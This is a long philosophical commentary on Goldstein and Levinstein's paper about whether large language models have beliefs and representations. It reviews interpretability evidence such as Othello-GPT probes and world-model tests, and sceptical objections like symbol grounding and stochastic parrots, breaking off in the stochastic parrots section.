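# Goldstein and Levinstein on Whether ChatGPT Has Beliefs and a Mind

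## What the paper asks and what it concludes

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) is a philosophy paper about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong and Benjamin Levinstein of the University of Illinois posted a first version in 2024, and the journal *Philosophy of AI* published a revised one in July 2026. Goldstein and Levinstein narrow the title's question to whether LLMs have beliefs, desires and intentions. In other words, they ask whether LLMs have a view of what the world is like, goals, and plans for reaching those goals given that view.

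Goldstein and Levinstein reach three conclusions. They are most confident that LLMs have robust internal representations of the world. They state this without qualification in the abstract but claim "quite strong evidence" for it in the introduction. The second wording is more accurate, because they are inferring the conclusion from experiments on particular networks. They think it is an open question whether LLMs also act in the stable, goal-promoting way that beliefs and desires require, since the models' behaviour in simple economic games is suggestive but not decisive. Finally, they hold that the best-known sceptical arguments against LLM representation fail. In both the abstract and the introduction they deny that these arguments "survive philosophical scrutiny", but they end the introduction more mildly, saying that many of the arguments have major shortcomings and deserve more careful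 development.

The paper leaves open whether ChatGPT has beliefs, though readers can easily mistake its conclusion for a yes or a no. *Does AI Have a Mind?* (2025), an HKU Bulletin profile of Goldstein's work, opens with "No, not yet", but a few paragraphs later reports that Goldstein is unsure whether today's models have beliefs and desires.

### How a language model works

An LLM takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token can be a word, part of a word, a numeral or a punctuation mark, but it is enough here to think of tokens as words. Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns some probability to "mat" and some to "banana".

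To predict the next token, the network first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. At this stage the list for "cat" contains information only about that word. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates the list for one token using the lists for earlier tokens, so the numbers for "sat" can encode that "cat" came just before, or that "cat" is the subject. A small network then refines the result before it passes to the next layer. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the finished list. To produce a paragraph, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process.

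Goldstein and Levinstein's argument depends on the distinction between a network's weights and its activations. The weights are numbers fixed by training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. The activations are temporary values that the network computes while it processes a prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein claim that the activations refer to things in the world and can be true or false of it.

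Developers set the weights in two phases. First they give the model the opening of a text, compare its probabilities with the word that came next, and adjust the weights to make that word more probable. For example, the model should learn to favour "way" after "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own". Repeating this over a vast amount of text makes the model very good at predicting the next word but still poor at conversation. So in the second phase, fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and developers train it to produce more of the kind that rate well.

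Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a language model might represent the world because doing so helps it predict text. They raise two reasons for doubt themselves. The first phase of training rewards plausible continuations, so a plausible falsehood can score higher than a truth that nobody would have written. A text-only model also has numbers for "rainbow" and "hammer" without ever having seen a rainbow or held a hammer.

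### Beliefs, desires and representations

Anna took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and she wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call this everyday way of explaining behaviour *folk psychology*. Strictly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) has it, the term names our practice of making sense of actions. Goldstein and Levinstein also use it for the states that the practice deals in, so for an LLM to "have a folk psychology" is for it to have beliefs, desires and intentions of its own. (It is not for the LLM to be good at explaining people.)

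Philosophers disagree about how much this kind of talk commits us to. On a realist reading, saying that Anna believes it will rain means that some inner state with that content helped cause her to take the umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls some other readings "light-duty". In Daniel Dennett's version, attributing beliefs is a quick, rough way to predict what a system will do, and beliefs are about as real as centres of gravity.

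The two theories of belief in the paper fall roughly on either side of that divide. Interpretationism, Dennett's family of views, is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. Representationalism, which the paper associates with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, is the view that a belief is an internal representation that plays the right causal role in the system. A representation is an internal state that is about something and can refer to it or be true or false of it. Interpretationism can be stated more or less strictly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes a formulation from later work by Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which the hypothesis used to predict the system's behaviour must include the claim that the system is rational.

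Neither definition mentions consciousness, and the paper mostly leaves that subject alone. But consciousness could still matter if representation depends on conscious experience. Goldstein and Levinstein largely set that view aside, remarking that it is difficult to say whether an AI could have the required properties. They focus instead on naturalistic theories, which explain representation by physical processes. A reader who thinks representation depends on conscious experience can accept every experimental result in the paper without being persuaded by its argument.

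Whether a chatbot's text *means* anything is a separate question from whether the chatbot has a psychology. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone with ordinary beliefs and desires who speaks no French and starts sounding out French sentences. It is debatable whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them, but nobody would doubt that the person has a psychology. Still, the two questions are connected. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* rests on the premises that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that LLMs cannot plausibly have them, and the second premise is a claim about psychology. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that the text does have meaning. One could hold that view without attributing beliefs to chatbots, for instance by supposing that words keep their public meaning no matter who or what produces them.

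### Why the answer matters

Goldstein and Levinstein think it matters whether ChatGPT has a mind, partly because people understand those they deal with mainly by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Since people increasingly deal with LLMs, it's worth finding out whether LLMs really have beliefs and desires or whether describing them that way is only an elaborate metaphor.

Whether ChatGPT has desires also bears on its moral status. On one influential account, to harm someone is to frustrate their desires, so a thing with no desires could not be harmed in that way. Even if ChatGPT has desires, frustrating them might not matter morally unless it also has something more, perhaps consciousness.

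The remaining reason is safety. Many people worry that powerful AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with humanity's, and much of that worry assumes that such systems will have goals and a perspective on how to reach them. The paper says that if something prevents them from having either, our understanding of what would make AI safe gets more complicated. That wording is careful, because a system without desires in the philosopher's sense could still do a great deal of damage.

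### The two-part test

To make the question tractable, Goldstein and Levinstein split it into the questions of whether an LLM has robust internal representations of the world and whether it has robust action dispositions, meaning stable tendencies to act in ways that would promote its goals if its beliefs were true. They chose these two because, they say, on nearly every theory, beliefs and desires consist of some combination of representations and dispositions to act.

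For an interpretationist, only the system's behaviour is directly relevant. A representationalist also requires inner states that guide the behaviour in the right way. The paper's strongest conclusion, which is about representation, therefore supports the representationalist's case far more than the interpretationist's.

For both halves of the question, Goldstein and Levinstein collect the conditions that existing theories set and check LLMs against each. There are five conditions for representation, ranging from carrying information about the world to having emerged from a process of selection, and this part takes up most of the paper. With this method, nobody has to decide first which theory is correct, because the choice doesn't matter here if LLMs meet the conditions of all the leading theories. But several of the conditions are only necessary ones, or only part of a longer set of requirements,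 so a system could meet one of them without representing the world.

Goldstein and Levinstein deliberately don't distinguish strictly between LLMs and the chatbots that companies build on them. They think of representation as primarily a question about the LLM and action as primarily about the chatbot.

### Cappelen and Dever's shorter route

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever don't think all this checking is necessary. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans, which knows, believes, wants and plans. They call this the Whole Hog Thesis.

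Cappelen and Dever start from what any user can observe. When asked for the capital of France, ChatGPT understands the question and answers that it is Paris. If it credits *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell and the user points out that Gareth Evans wrote it, ChatGPT acknowledges the mistake and corrects itself. Cappelen and Dever then use a chain of conditionals to argue that granting ChatGPT even one such mental state leads to granting it most of a mind. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is also a speech act, and therefore an action. Actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals.

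Goldstein and Levinstein call their approach "top-down" because it begins with what existing theories require. Cappelen and Dever think it is wrong to begin there or with computational details. They point out that humans are black boxes too, and that we learn that other people have rich mental lives without probing their neurons or first settling the philosophy of mind.

The argument depends on whether "it understood my question" is an observation. A sceptic will say that it is an interpretation, and a shaky one, because developers trained the system to produce the text that an understanding speaker would produce. On that view, the output looks the same with or without understanding, so one has to look for evidence elsewhere, for example inside the system. Cappelen and Dever spend several chapters resisting this view. Without the opening premise, the chain of inferences cannot start, which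 is a good reason to want an argument that does not need it.

They also argue that finding an internal representation with the tools of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. This argument bears directly on the method of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*.

Goldstein and Levinstein support the "not sufficient" half with an example. Researchers isolate one neuron in an image classifier, work out which picture would activate it most, and conclude from that picture that the neuron detects dog snouts. But the picture is only pixels. The researchers supplied the label "dog snout", and nothing so far makes the neuron's activity *about* snouts. Similarly, if a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought of Aristotle, that would not mean you were thinking of Argentina.

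This is a good objection to reading contents straight off a network, but a weaker one to Goldstein and Levinstein, because theories of representation are meant to supply the missing ingredient. If a state carries information about snouts, drives the output accordingly, and arose because tracking snouts lowered the training error, then those facts are a candidate explanation of what makes it about snouts. Cappelen and Dever themselves allow that findings from inside the network could support conclusions about content when combined with further philosophical argument.

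The "not necessary" half is a real disagreement. Suppose a speaker produces sentences by rough shortcuts, and a separate module, or even a consulting linguist, occasionally corrects the shortcuts against the rules of grammar. Cappelen and Dever hold that this person is following the rules, although nobody scanning the brain in mid-sentence would find them. By the same argument, an LLM could be reasoning even if a search inside it found no logical steps. If they are right, negative results from inside the networks are weaker evidence than users of the top-down method assume.

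Goldstein and Levinstein also raise a possibility that would trouble both camps. LLMs may be so unlike the minds we know that there is no determinate fact about whether our concepts of mind apply to them, or they may show that existing theories of representation are flawed. It might then be better to redesign the concepts to suit the new cases, which is called conceptual engineering. Goldstein and Levinstein say they lack the scope to pursue this, but that their findings about representation could still be useful for the redesign, depending on whether the new concepts are sensitive to representation at all.

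### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The published version adds the contrast with Cappelen and Dever and the caveat about concepts. It also makes a less obvious change to the logic of the test. In the introduction to their preprint, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) wrote that passing both halves of the test would be enough for an LLM to have a folk psychology. In the 2026 introduction, they omit that sentence and say only that they focus on the two halves because nearly every theory explains belief and desire by some combination of them.

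The omission is an improvement. A system could have accurate inner representations and stable habits of action without the representations guiding its actions. A representationalist would not call those representations beliefs. Both versions make much the same point in their last section, so the 2024 sentence claimed more than the rest of the paper could support.

In 2024, Goldstein and Levinstein described LLMs as trained to predict text "and then to tell people what they want to hear". In the published version, they limit their worry about training to the prediction phase and note that later training adds other rewards.

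Much of the new material strengthens the case for representation. It includes methods for finding interpretable features in activations without specifying them in advance, and work that traces the intermediate steps between prompt and answer in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

But Goldstein and Levinstein added a passage on results that point the other way. Some were already in the preprint, such as the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A. Others are new. GPT-4o and models of similar quality failed on simple variants of Cheryl's birthday puzzle, a logic problem about what people know of one another's knowledge. And a network that plays legal moves in the board game Othello may choose them using thousands of one-off rules instead of a few principles. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations may exist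 in some sense but be extremely complex and sensitive to context. That may be so, but the same explanation could be given for many other failures, and it fits poorly with the word "robust".

In the published version, Goldstein and Levinstein also concede that the conditions on representation come in degrees, and that a Roomba robot vacuum may satisfy some of them a little. They reply that LLMs satisfy them to a higher degree, but allow that there may be no determinate fact about how closely a system's processing must resemble ordinary reasoning before it counts as representing. They now say their aim is to clarify the terms of the debate rather than settle it.

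The last major addition concerns agents, which are LLMs that carry out long tasks with tools such as code editors and web browsers. The 2024 text relied almost entirely on economic games and a robot arm. Much better evidence of goal-directed action comes from coding agents that break a goal into steps, test their work and revise the plan when it fails. Goldstein and Levinstein call this evidence striking, but the 2026 abstract still describes the data on LLM action as "inconclusive", as the 2024 abstract did.

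## The evidence that language models represent the world

Goldstein and Levinstein rest much of their case on a small network that plays Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change discs in several directions, so working out the board position from a list of moves takes some effort.

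Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on such lists. It has the same basic design as the GPT models, but only eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Nobody gave it the rules or any information that the tokens stood for places on a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

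Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network on games that never began with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the new network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein think the network succeeds because it represents the board. They go through their five conditions in turn to argue that LLMs in general represent the world.

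### Carrying information

Fred Dretske and others have argued that a system can represent the world only if its states carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. On Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that p exactly when p has a probability of 1 given that state, as long as certain background conditions hold. On a weaker definition, the state only has to raise the probability of p.

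Researchers look for such information with probes, which are small separate classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, then tested them on positions not used in the probes' training. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. Always guessing "empty" would misclassify about 47%. A better comparison is the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, which misclassified about 26%. The difference between 26% and 1.7% comes from what Othello-GPT learned.

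The random network still did better than guessing, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. This points to a weakness in Dretske's test. The moves and the rules together fix the board, so any state that preserves the whole list of moves also fixes the colour of every square with probability 1. A list of moves on a sheet of paper would therefore pass the test. But the specific pattern that the probe reads as "black" fails it, because the square occasionally isn't black. The pattern passes only the weaker test, which is very easy to pass.

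The probe result is stronger than the condition requires, because it shows that the network has turned the moves into a form from which a simple classifier can read off the board. The classifier's simplicity matters because a powerful probe might compute the board itself. Li and colleagues needed a probe with a hidden layer, since their linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, never got below a 20% error rate. But Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". This makes sense for a network that has to predict legal moves for whichever player is next.

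The finding also holds in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. Using a method that needs no labelled positions, they recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy. They also found that the models had learned similar features of the board.

### Making a difference to the output

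A probe can find something that the network never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a version of Othello-GPT whose activations only preserve the list of moves, while the probe learns the rules of Othello during its own training and works out the position from those moves. The probe would be just as accurate, but the network wouldn't represent the board. They therefore add Jerry Fodor's condition that a representation must help cause what the system does.

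To test this, Li and colleagues took a position, chose one square and edited the network's activations until the probe's output for that square changed, say from white to black. They then let the network finish its computation. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, so if the network relies on this representation, it should now predict the legal moves for the edited board.

After the edit, the network's predictions mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues counted the legal moves that the network missed on that board and the illegal ones that it predicted. The edit reduced these errors from an average of 2.68 per position to 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 cases, where the edited positions could not occur in a legal game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

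These edits give the best evidence in the paper that a network's states can be true or false. After an edit, the activations indicate a black disc where the game has put a white one, and the network moves as if the disc were black. But the later layers tended to restore the original colour, so Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit at each layer from their starting point to the end.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also reports evidence of this kind for a commercial chatbot model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that tend to occur with a recognisable concept, and graphed how some features cause others on the way from a prompt to an answer. When the model writes rhyming poetry, features for a possible rhyme become active before it begins the line that will end with that rhyme. When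 a question takes two steps, the model combines separately stored facts. Many of the same features are active for a concept whether the prompt is in English, French or Chinese.

The graphs trace only part of the computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* treats them as a source of hypotheses, which the researchers then check by perturbing the features and watching the output. Those checks provide most of the evidence that the model uses the features. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that finding features without labels already helps with the worry that a model may not use what a probe finds. Finding them this way shows that the researchers' labels didn't create the pattern, but the model could still contain the pattern without using it.

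### Reasoning with a model of the world

Fodor also required that representations lead to behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Someone who believes that the shop is shut and that only the shop sells milk should not set out to buy milk. This condition matters most to Goldstein and Levinstein because they want to know about beliefs and desires specifically. As evidence that LLMs meet it, they point to LLMs' world models, which are internal representations of how some part of the world works that LLMs can use in new cases.

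They don't think Othello is enough here. The rules of the game are a kind of grammar that allows some moves and forbids others, and a network could master them without grasping anything about physical causes. So they turn to a study of household objects, among others. (They also cite experiments on modular addition and on hidden random processes.)

In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, Musker and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 stories that psychologists had written for people. In one, Jane ties a bundle of thick cloth to a four-foot stick to wipe up a spill, and John later uses it on another spill. The question is whether the object is a mop. Other versions change one detail, such as what the bundle is made of (plastic bags, for instance) or why Jane made the object. According to the theory behind the stories, people judge with a causal model in which an object's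 history affects what it can do mainly through its physical structure. Once they know the structure, the history should matter much less.

GPT-4's judgments followed this pattern and correlated with people's at 0.88 for yes-or-no answers and 0.92 on a seven-point scale. GPT-3's yes-or-no answers correlated at 0.81 but agreed with the theory in only four of six key comparisons, so a high correlation is weak evidence that a model reasons causally. The study also covered only three objects (a mop, a pencil and a whistle) and examined only the models' answers. Musker and Pavlick themselves hesitate to infer human-like processing. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that GPT-4's answers can potentially be read as signs of a world model because other researchers have found world models inside LLMs, but those researchers examined networks other than GPT-4.

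#### City maps and seating plans

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test of world models in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. If two taxi routes reach the same corner on the way to the same destination, the same onward routes are legal after both, so a network with a coherent map should treat them alike. It should also distinguish routes that reach different corners, wherever the streets ahead differ.

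Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The networks did very well on the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could recover the current intersection more than 90% of the time. But the network trained on shortest routes treated two routes to the same place alike in only 10% of cases, and the best network, trained on random walks, did so in only 50%. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the best network's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They got a much better map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's, so occasional random errors don't explain the result.

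The incoherence made the shortest-route network bad at handling detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced one turn in ten with the legal turn the network ranked lowest, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 6%. Goldstein and Levinstein summarise the study as showing that internal models vary in coherence, which is accurate but understates the problem. The result most damaging to their argument is that a probe can find the right intersection in a network whose map is incoherent.

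Goldstein and Levinstein could have made more of the Othello results. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 98% or better on all of Vafa and colleagues' measures. The version trained on championship games almost never treated two routes to the same board alike. This measure may be a little unfair to the championship network, since it learned to predict human players, and how they reached a position might help predict their next move. But that wouldn't explain its illegal moves. When one move in ten was swapped at random for another legal one, only 5% of the championship network's games remained legal, compared with 97% for the other network.

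GPT-4 did poorly too. It solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues settled who sat where. But when two sets of clues left open exactly the same arrangements, its answers about which further clues were possible usually differed between the two sets, and it scored only 21% on this measure. GPT-4 is an old model, and these scores are weak evidence about its successors. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also points out a technical problem with results like these, since they depend on a threshold for which continuations count as ones the model allows. It proposes searching instead for move sequences that make a model fail. But it too warns that probes can make a world model look sound when it isn't.

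#### Thousands of narrow rules

Researchers who analysed Othello-GPT in 2024 found that it seems to work out the state of the board using many narrow rules. One neuron, for example, becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It is also sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct the error. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it doesn't.

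Part of this may come from the network's design. A person following a game keeps a picture of the board and updates it after each move. A transformer can't quite do that, because its early layers can't use the finished result for one position when they process the next. Running many rules in parallel may be the practical alternative.

Together with Vafa and colleagues' scores, this finding shows that "robust" can mean either getting the right result across a huge range of positions or getting it by a general method. Othello-GPT is robust in the first sense, but it relies on a patchwork of narrow rules. That is no problem if Fodor's condition concerns only which conclusions follow from which states, but if reasoning requires general principles, a rule about A4 that is useless one row down is a poor example of it. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that the patchwork may make the system "less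 psychological", but they don't say how context-sensitive a representation can be before it stops counting as robust.

### Mirroring the structure of the world

A map represents a city partly because distances on the page correspond to distances on the ground. On structural theories, the relations among mental representations must likewise mirror relations among the things they represent.

The best evidence on this point concerns geography. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of place names through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. On the largest model, probes explained 91% of the variation in location for places around the world, but only 36% for places within New York City. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died and when songs, films and books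 came out.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the geography might come from the probe rather than the model. If the model stored only which country each place is in, a probe could learn where the countries are and put every town at the centre of its country. So they trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. On a measure where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned the layout, and say it doesn't fully rule out the alternative.

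Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether Llama-2 uses the representations they found. In the 7-billion-parameter version, they fixed the value of a single neuron that tracks dates and asked the model which decade a famous song, film or book came from. The model's answer changed when they changed the value. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss this study under reasoning, but it fits better here. Gurnee and Tegmark say that a map and a timeline are ingredients of a causal world model, but that they haven't shown that Llama-2 has such a model.

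The work on direction and colour is weaker than Goldstein and Levinstein make it sound. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 example grids, each with a single 1 among zeros and a label such as "north" or "east" for the 1's position. They then tested it on directions missing from the examples. Goldstein and Levinstein report that it could answer correctly, but its first answer was right 30% of the time, compared with 13% for picking one of the eight directions at random.

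GPT-3 had to name colours from their red, green and blue values. Its first answer was right 23% of the time, which is far above chance with 367 names to choose from. But the scoring was lenient. For example, "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". The prompts always included all six primary and secondary colours, including blue, so Goldstein and Levinstein are mistaken when they write that GPT-3 could generalise to blue from examples of red alone.

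As a control, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole space of colours, so that "red" went with the numbers for some other colour while the relations between colours stayed the same. GPT-3 scored 21%, about as well as before, but only 11% when they shuffled the colours at random. So it was using the structure and not just recalling memorised pairs. But the same result shows why structure alone can't settle what a state is about. If the network of colour concepts fits the rotated colours as well as the real ones, something else must determine that "red" means red. Goldstein and Levinstein accept this and say that other conditions are needed too.

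None of this used GPT-3's activations. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) did look inside text-only models. They found that the relations among the models' representations of colour words partly match the relations among colours as people see them.

### Selection

Toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. On teleosemantic theories, those states represent such objects because tracking them helped earlier toads catch flies, and natural selection kept the states for that reason. These theories also have an attractive account of error. When a toad snaps at a pellet, its visual state is not doing what it was selected to do.

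Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training does for LLMs what evolution did for toads. Training keeps weight settings that reduce prediction error, much as evolution keeps traits that help an animal survive and reproduce. Mutations are random, while training moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. They think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes make clear what the system is supposed to do and what would count as doing it badly.

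They seem right about randomness. A teleosemantic theory needs a trait to exist because of what it did, and the source of the variation does not seem to matter. The lack of copying is a more serious difference. Today's hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, which led to more hearts, and some versions of the theory define functions through this kind of ancestry. Training, however, adjusts one network in place. One could reply that a useful setting survives from one adjustment to the next because it was useful, but that changes the theory a little to fit the case.

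The argument also has to reach particular states. That training selects for low error doesn't by itself show that it selected any given pattern for tracking the board, or for tracking France. In Othello-GPT the step is fairly safe, because the board determines which moves are legal and the edits show that the network uses its representation of it. For a chatbot, someone would have to make that case feature by feature. (Some critics object that training on text can select only for predicting text.)

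### Does any one model meet all five?

Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence comes from different systems, so it doesn't show that any one system has all the features they describe. They draw on studies of a small network trained only on Othello, Llama-2 models without chatbot training, the answers (but not the internals) of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These systems have much in common, so a finding in one is some reason to expect it in another. But networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes show that a transformer can also learn to predict very well without a coherent model of its subject.

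Claude 3.5 Haiku is the best single candidate among chatbots for representing the world. It has features that carry information, and perturbing them changes its output. At least in the cases that Lindsey and colleagues traced, it combines stored facts and prepares rhymes in advance, which looks like reasoning. If training counts as selection for any LLM, it counts for this one. Evidence of structure is missing, however. Haiku shares features across languages, which is a sign of abstraction but doesn't show that the relations among the features mirror anything in the world. The evidence for Llama-2 is nearly the reverse. There is good evidence that it has a map, a little evidence that it uses the map, and nothing comparable on reasoning. It would be surprising if Haiku had no similar map, but this is an inference.

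These studies offer no evidence from activations for OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. So "quite strong evidence" seems right for certain representations in certain models, but applying it to ChatGPT or to LLMs in general assumes that the models are alike internally.

The comparison with a Roomba is a bigger problem for the argument than Goldstein and Levinstein allow. A robot vacuum that maps the rooms it cleans has states that carry information about the walls, guide its movements and mirror the layout of the flat, probably much better than Llama-2's activations mirror New York. Its designers chose those states for that purpose. If LLMs have a much stronger claim to represent the world than a Roomba does, as Goldstein and Levinstein think, it must be because they can use what they represent in a far wider range of tasks and inferences. That advantage falls under the reasoning condition, where the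 evidence is most divided.

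## Replies to those who deny that language models represent anything

A sceptic can accept the results of all these experiments and still deny that language models represent anything. Goldstein and Levinstein answer three arguments for that view: that the models have no contact with the world, that their training rewards only the prediction of text, and that they rely on memory and shortcuts. In a long footnote, they also answer an argument that a system which can't change its mind has no beliefs.

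### No contact with the world

Imagine trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, so you never find out what any of them stands for. Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to explain the symbol grounding problem, which is how a system's symbols could mean anything apart from what people read into them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that LLMs face a version of the same problem, since the numbers they work with come from text alone. (They think some models can overcome it.)

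Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of this objection in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other islander invents a catapult and wants to discuss it. Bender and Koller think the octopus will fail at this, because it has never been able to connect the signals with anything on land.

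That prediction now looks wrong. Bender and Koller used a question about coconut catapults as one of their test cases, and Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that LLMs often answer such questions plausibly. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore consider an octopus whose answers are always good and ask whether its messages would mean anything. This case is harder for defenders of LLMs because they can't refute it by pointing to good performance.

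Goldstein and Levinstein don't decide whether the octopus represents the catapult. They say it carries information about the catapult, since it can predict what people will say about it. But they find it unclear whether the octopus has internal states that mirror the catapult's structure, drive the octopus's predictions, or arose because they tracked the catapult. Withholding judgment is enough to block an argument that relies on our intuition that the octopus represents nothing, but it doesn't show that LLMs represent anything.

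The objection is more precise when it starts from a causal theory, on which a mental state is about whatever causes it in the right way. Such theories explain why a photograph of one identical twin isn't a photograph of the other. Text, not cats, directly causes an LLM's cat-related activations.

One reply is that an LLM's activations can be about cats because cats caused the text it was trained on. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people think about enriched uranium without ever having been near any, because they learned about it from others. An LLM could be one more link in such a causal chain. This shows that second-hand contact can be enough, but it doesn't explain what makes an activation about cats instead of some other link in the chain, such as the writer's opinion of cats. The connection between text and its subject is also loose, because people often write about things that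 are absent, long past or fictional, as Williams (2025) notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

Another reply uses Dennis Stampe's example of a barometer. A low reading represents a coming storm, although neither causes the other. A drop in air pressure causes both. So a state can represent something that didn't cause it. But a barometer represents storms to the people who read it, and Harnad was asking for meaning that doesn't depend on a reader.

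### Guessing what produced the text

Goldstein and Levinstein's more interesting reply is that a capable enough system could form hypotheses about where its text comes from. Scientists reason this way when they infer microscopic causes from what they observe. An octopus with an underwater Wikipedia might work out that somebody writes the articles, and what kind of world the writers live in.

Goldstein and Levinstein admit that direct evidence of this is limited, but they find support in an experiment. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on the output of artificial processes, without giving them the processes' inner states. One process, which they use as an illustration, prints 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. If you start reading at an unknown point and see a 0, it came from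 either the fixed 0 step or the random step. The fixed step always prints 0 and the random step does so half the time, so the fixed step is twice as likely to be the source, and the chance that a 1 comes next is two in three.

A good reader has to remember more than the odds for the next digit. If you have seen only "01", the next digit must be the random one. If you have seen only "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Either way, the odds for the next digit are even. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a three in four chance of being 1 in the second.

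Shai and colleagues tested whether networks keep track of such differences, using two more complicated processes. In one, the probabilities an ideal reader would assign to the hidden states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the network's activations reproduced that fractal. When the researchers shuffled which probabilities went with which input, the pattern collapsed, so the map hadn't created it. In the other process, many sets of hidden-state probabilities give the same odds for the next token. Distances between the network's activations closely matched distances between those sets of probabilities (R² = 0.95) but not distances between next-token odds (R² = 0.31).

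Shai and colleagues' result is a strong answer to anyone who thinks that a network trained to predict the next word can keep track only of the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein call it concrete evidence that LLMs can connect symbols to underlying reality, which is too strong a conclusion. The processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the networks use these probabilities to update their predictions. Shai and colleagues also point out that infinitely many hidden processes could produce the same sequences. They expect a network to learn the simplest description, which amounts to a set of probabilities for everything that might come next. A sceptic can therefore say that the network represents possible continuations of the text rather than the process that produces it.

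Goldstein and Levinstein's last reply is that models such as GPT-4o and Gemini also take images as input, so showing that text-only models lack representations would be a "Pyrrhic" victory. This reply works against Harnad, whose own solution was to tie symbols to sensory representations, but not against someone who asks how any internal state comes to be about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network trained on recordings of everything that millions of people have ever seen, heard and done. It would have far more information than any LLM, but it would still be predicting recordings. They conclude that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

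### Stochastic parrots

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021. When people talk, they try to work out what the other person knows and means. Bender and her colleagues argue that an LLM's training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, so its text has no intention or model of the world behind it, and readers supply the meaning themselves.

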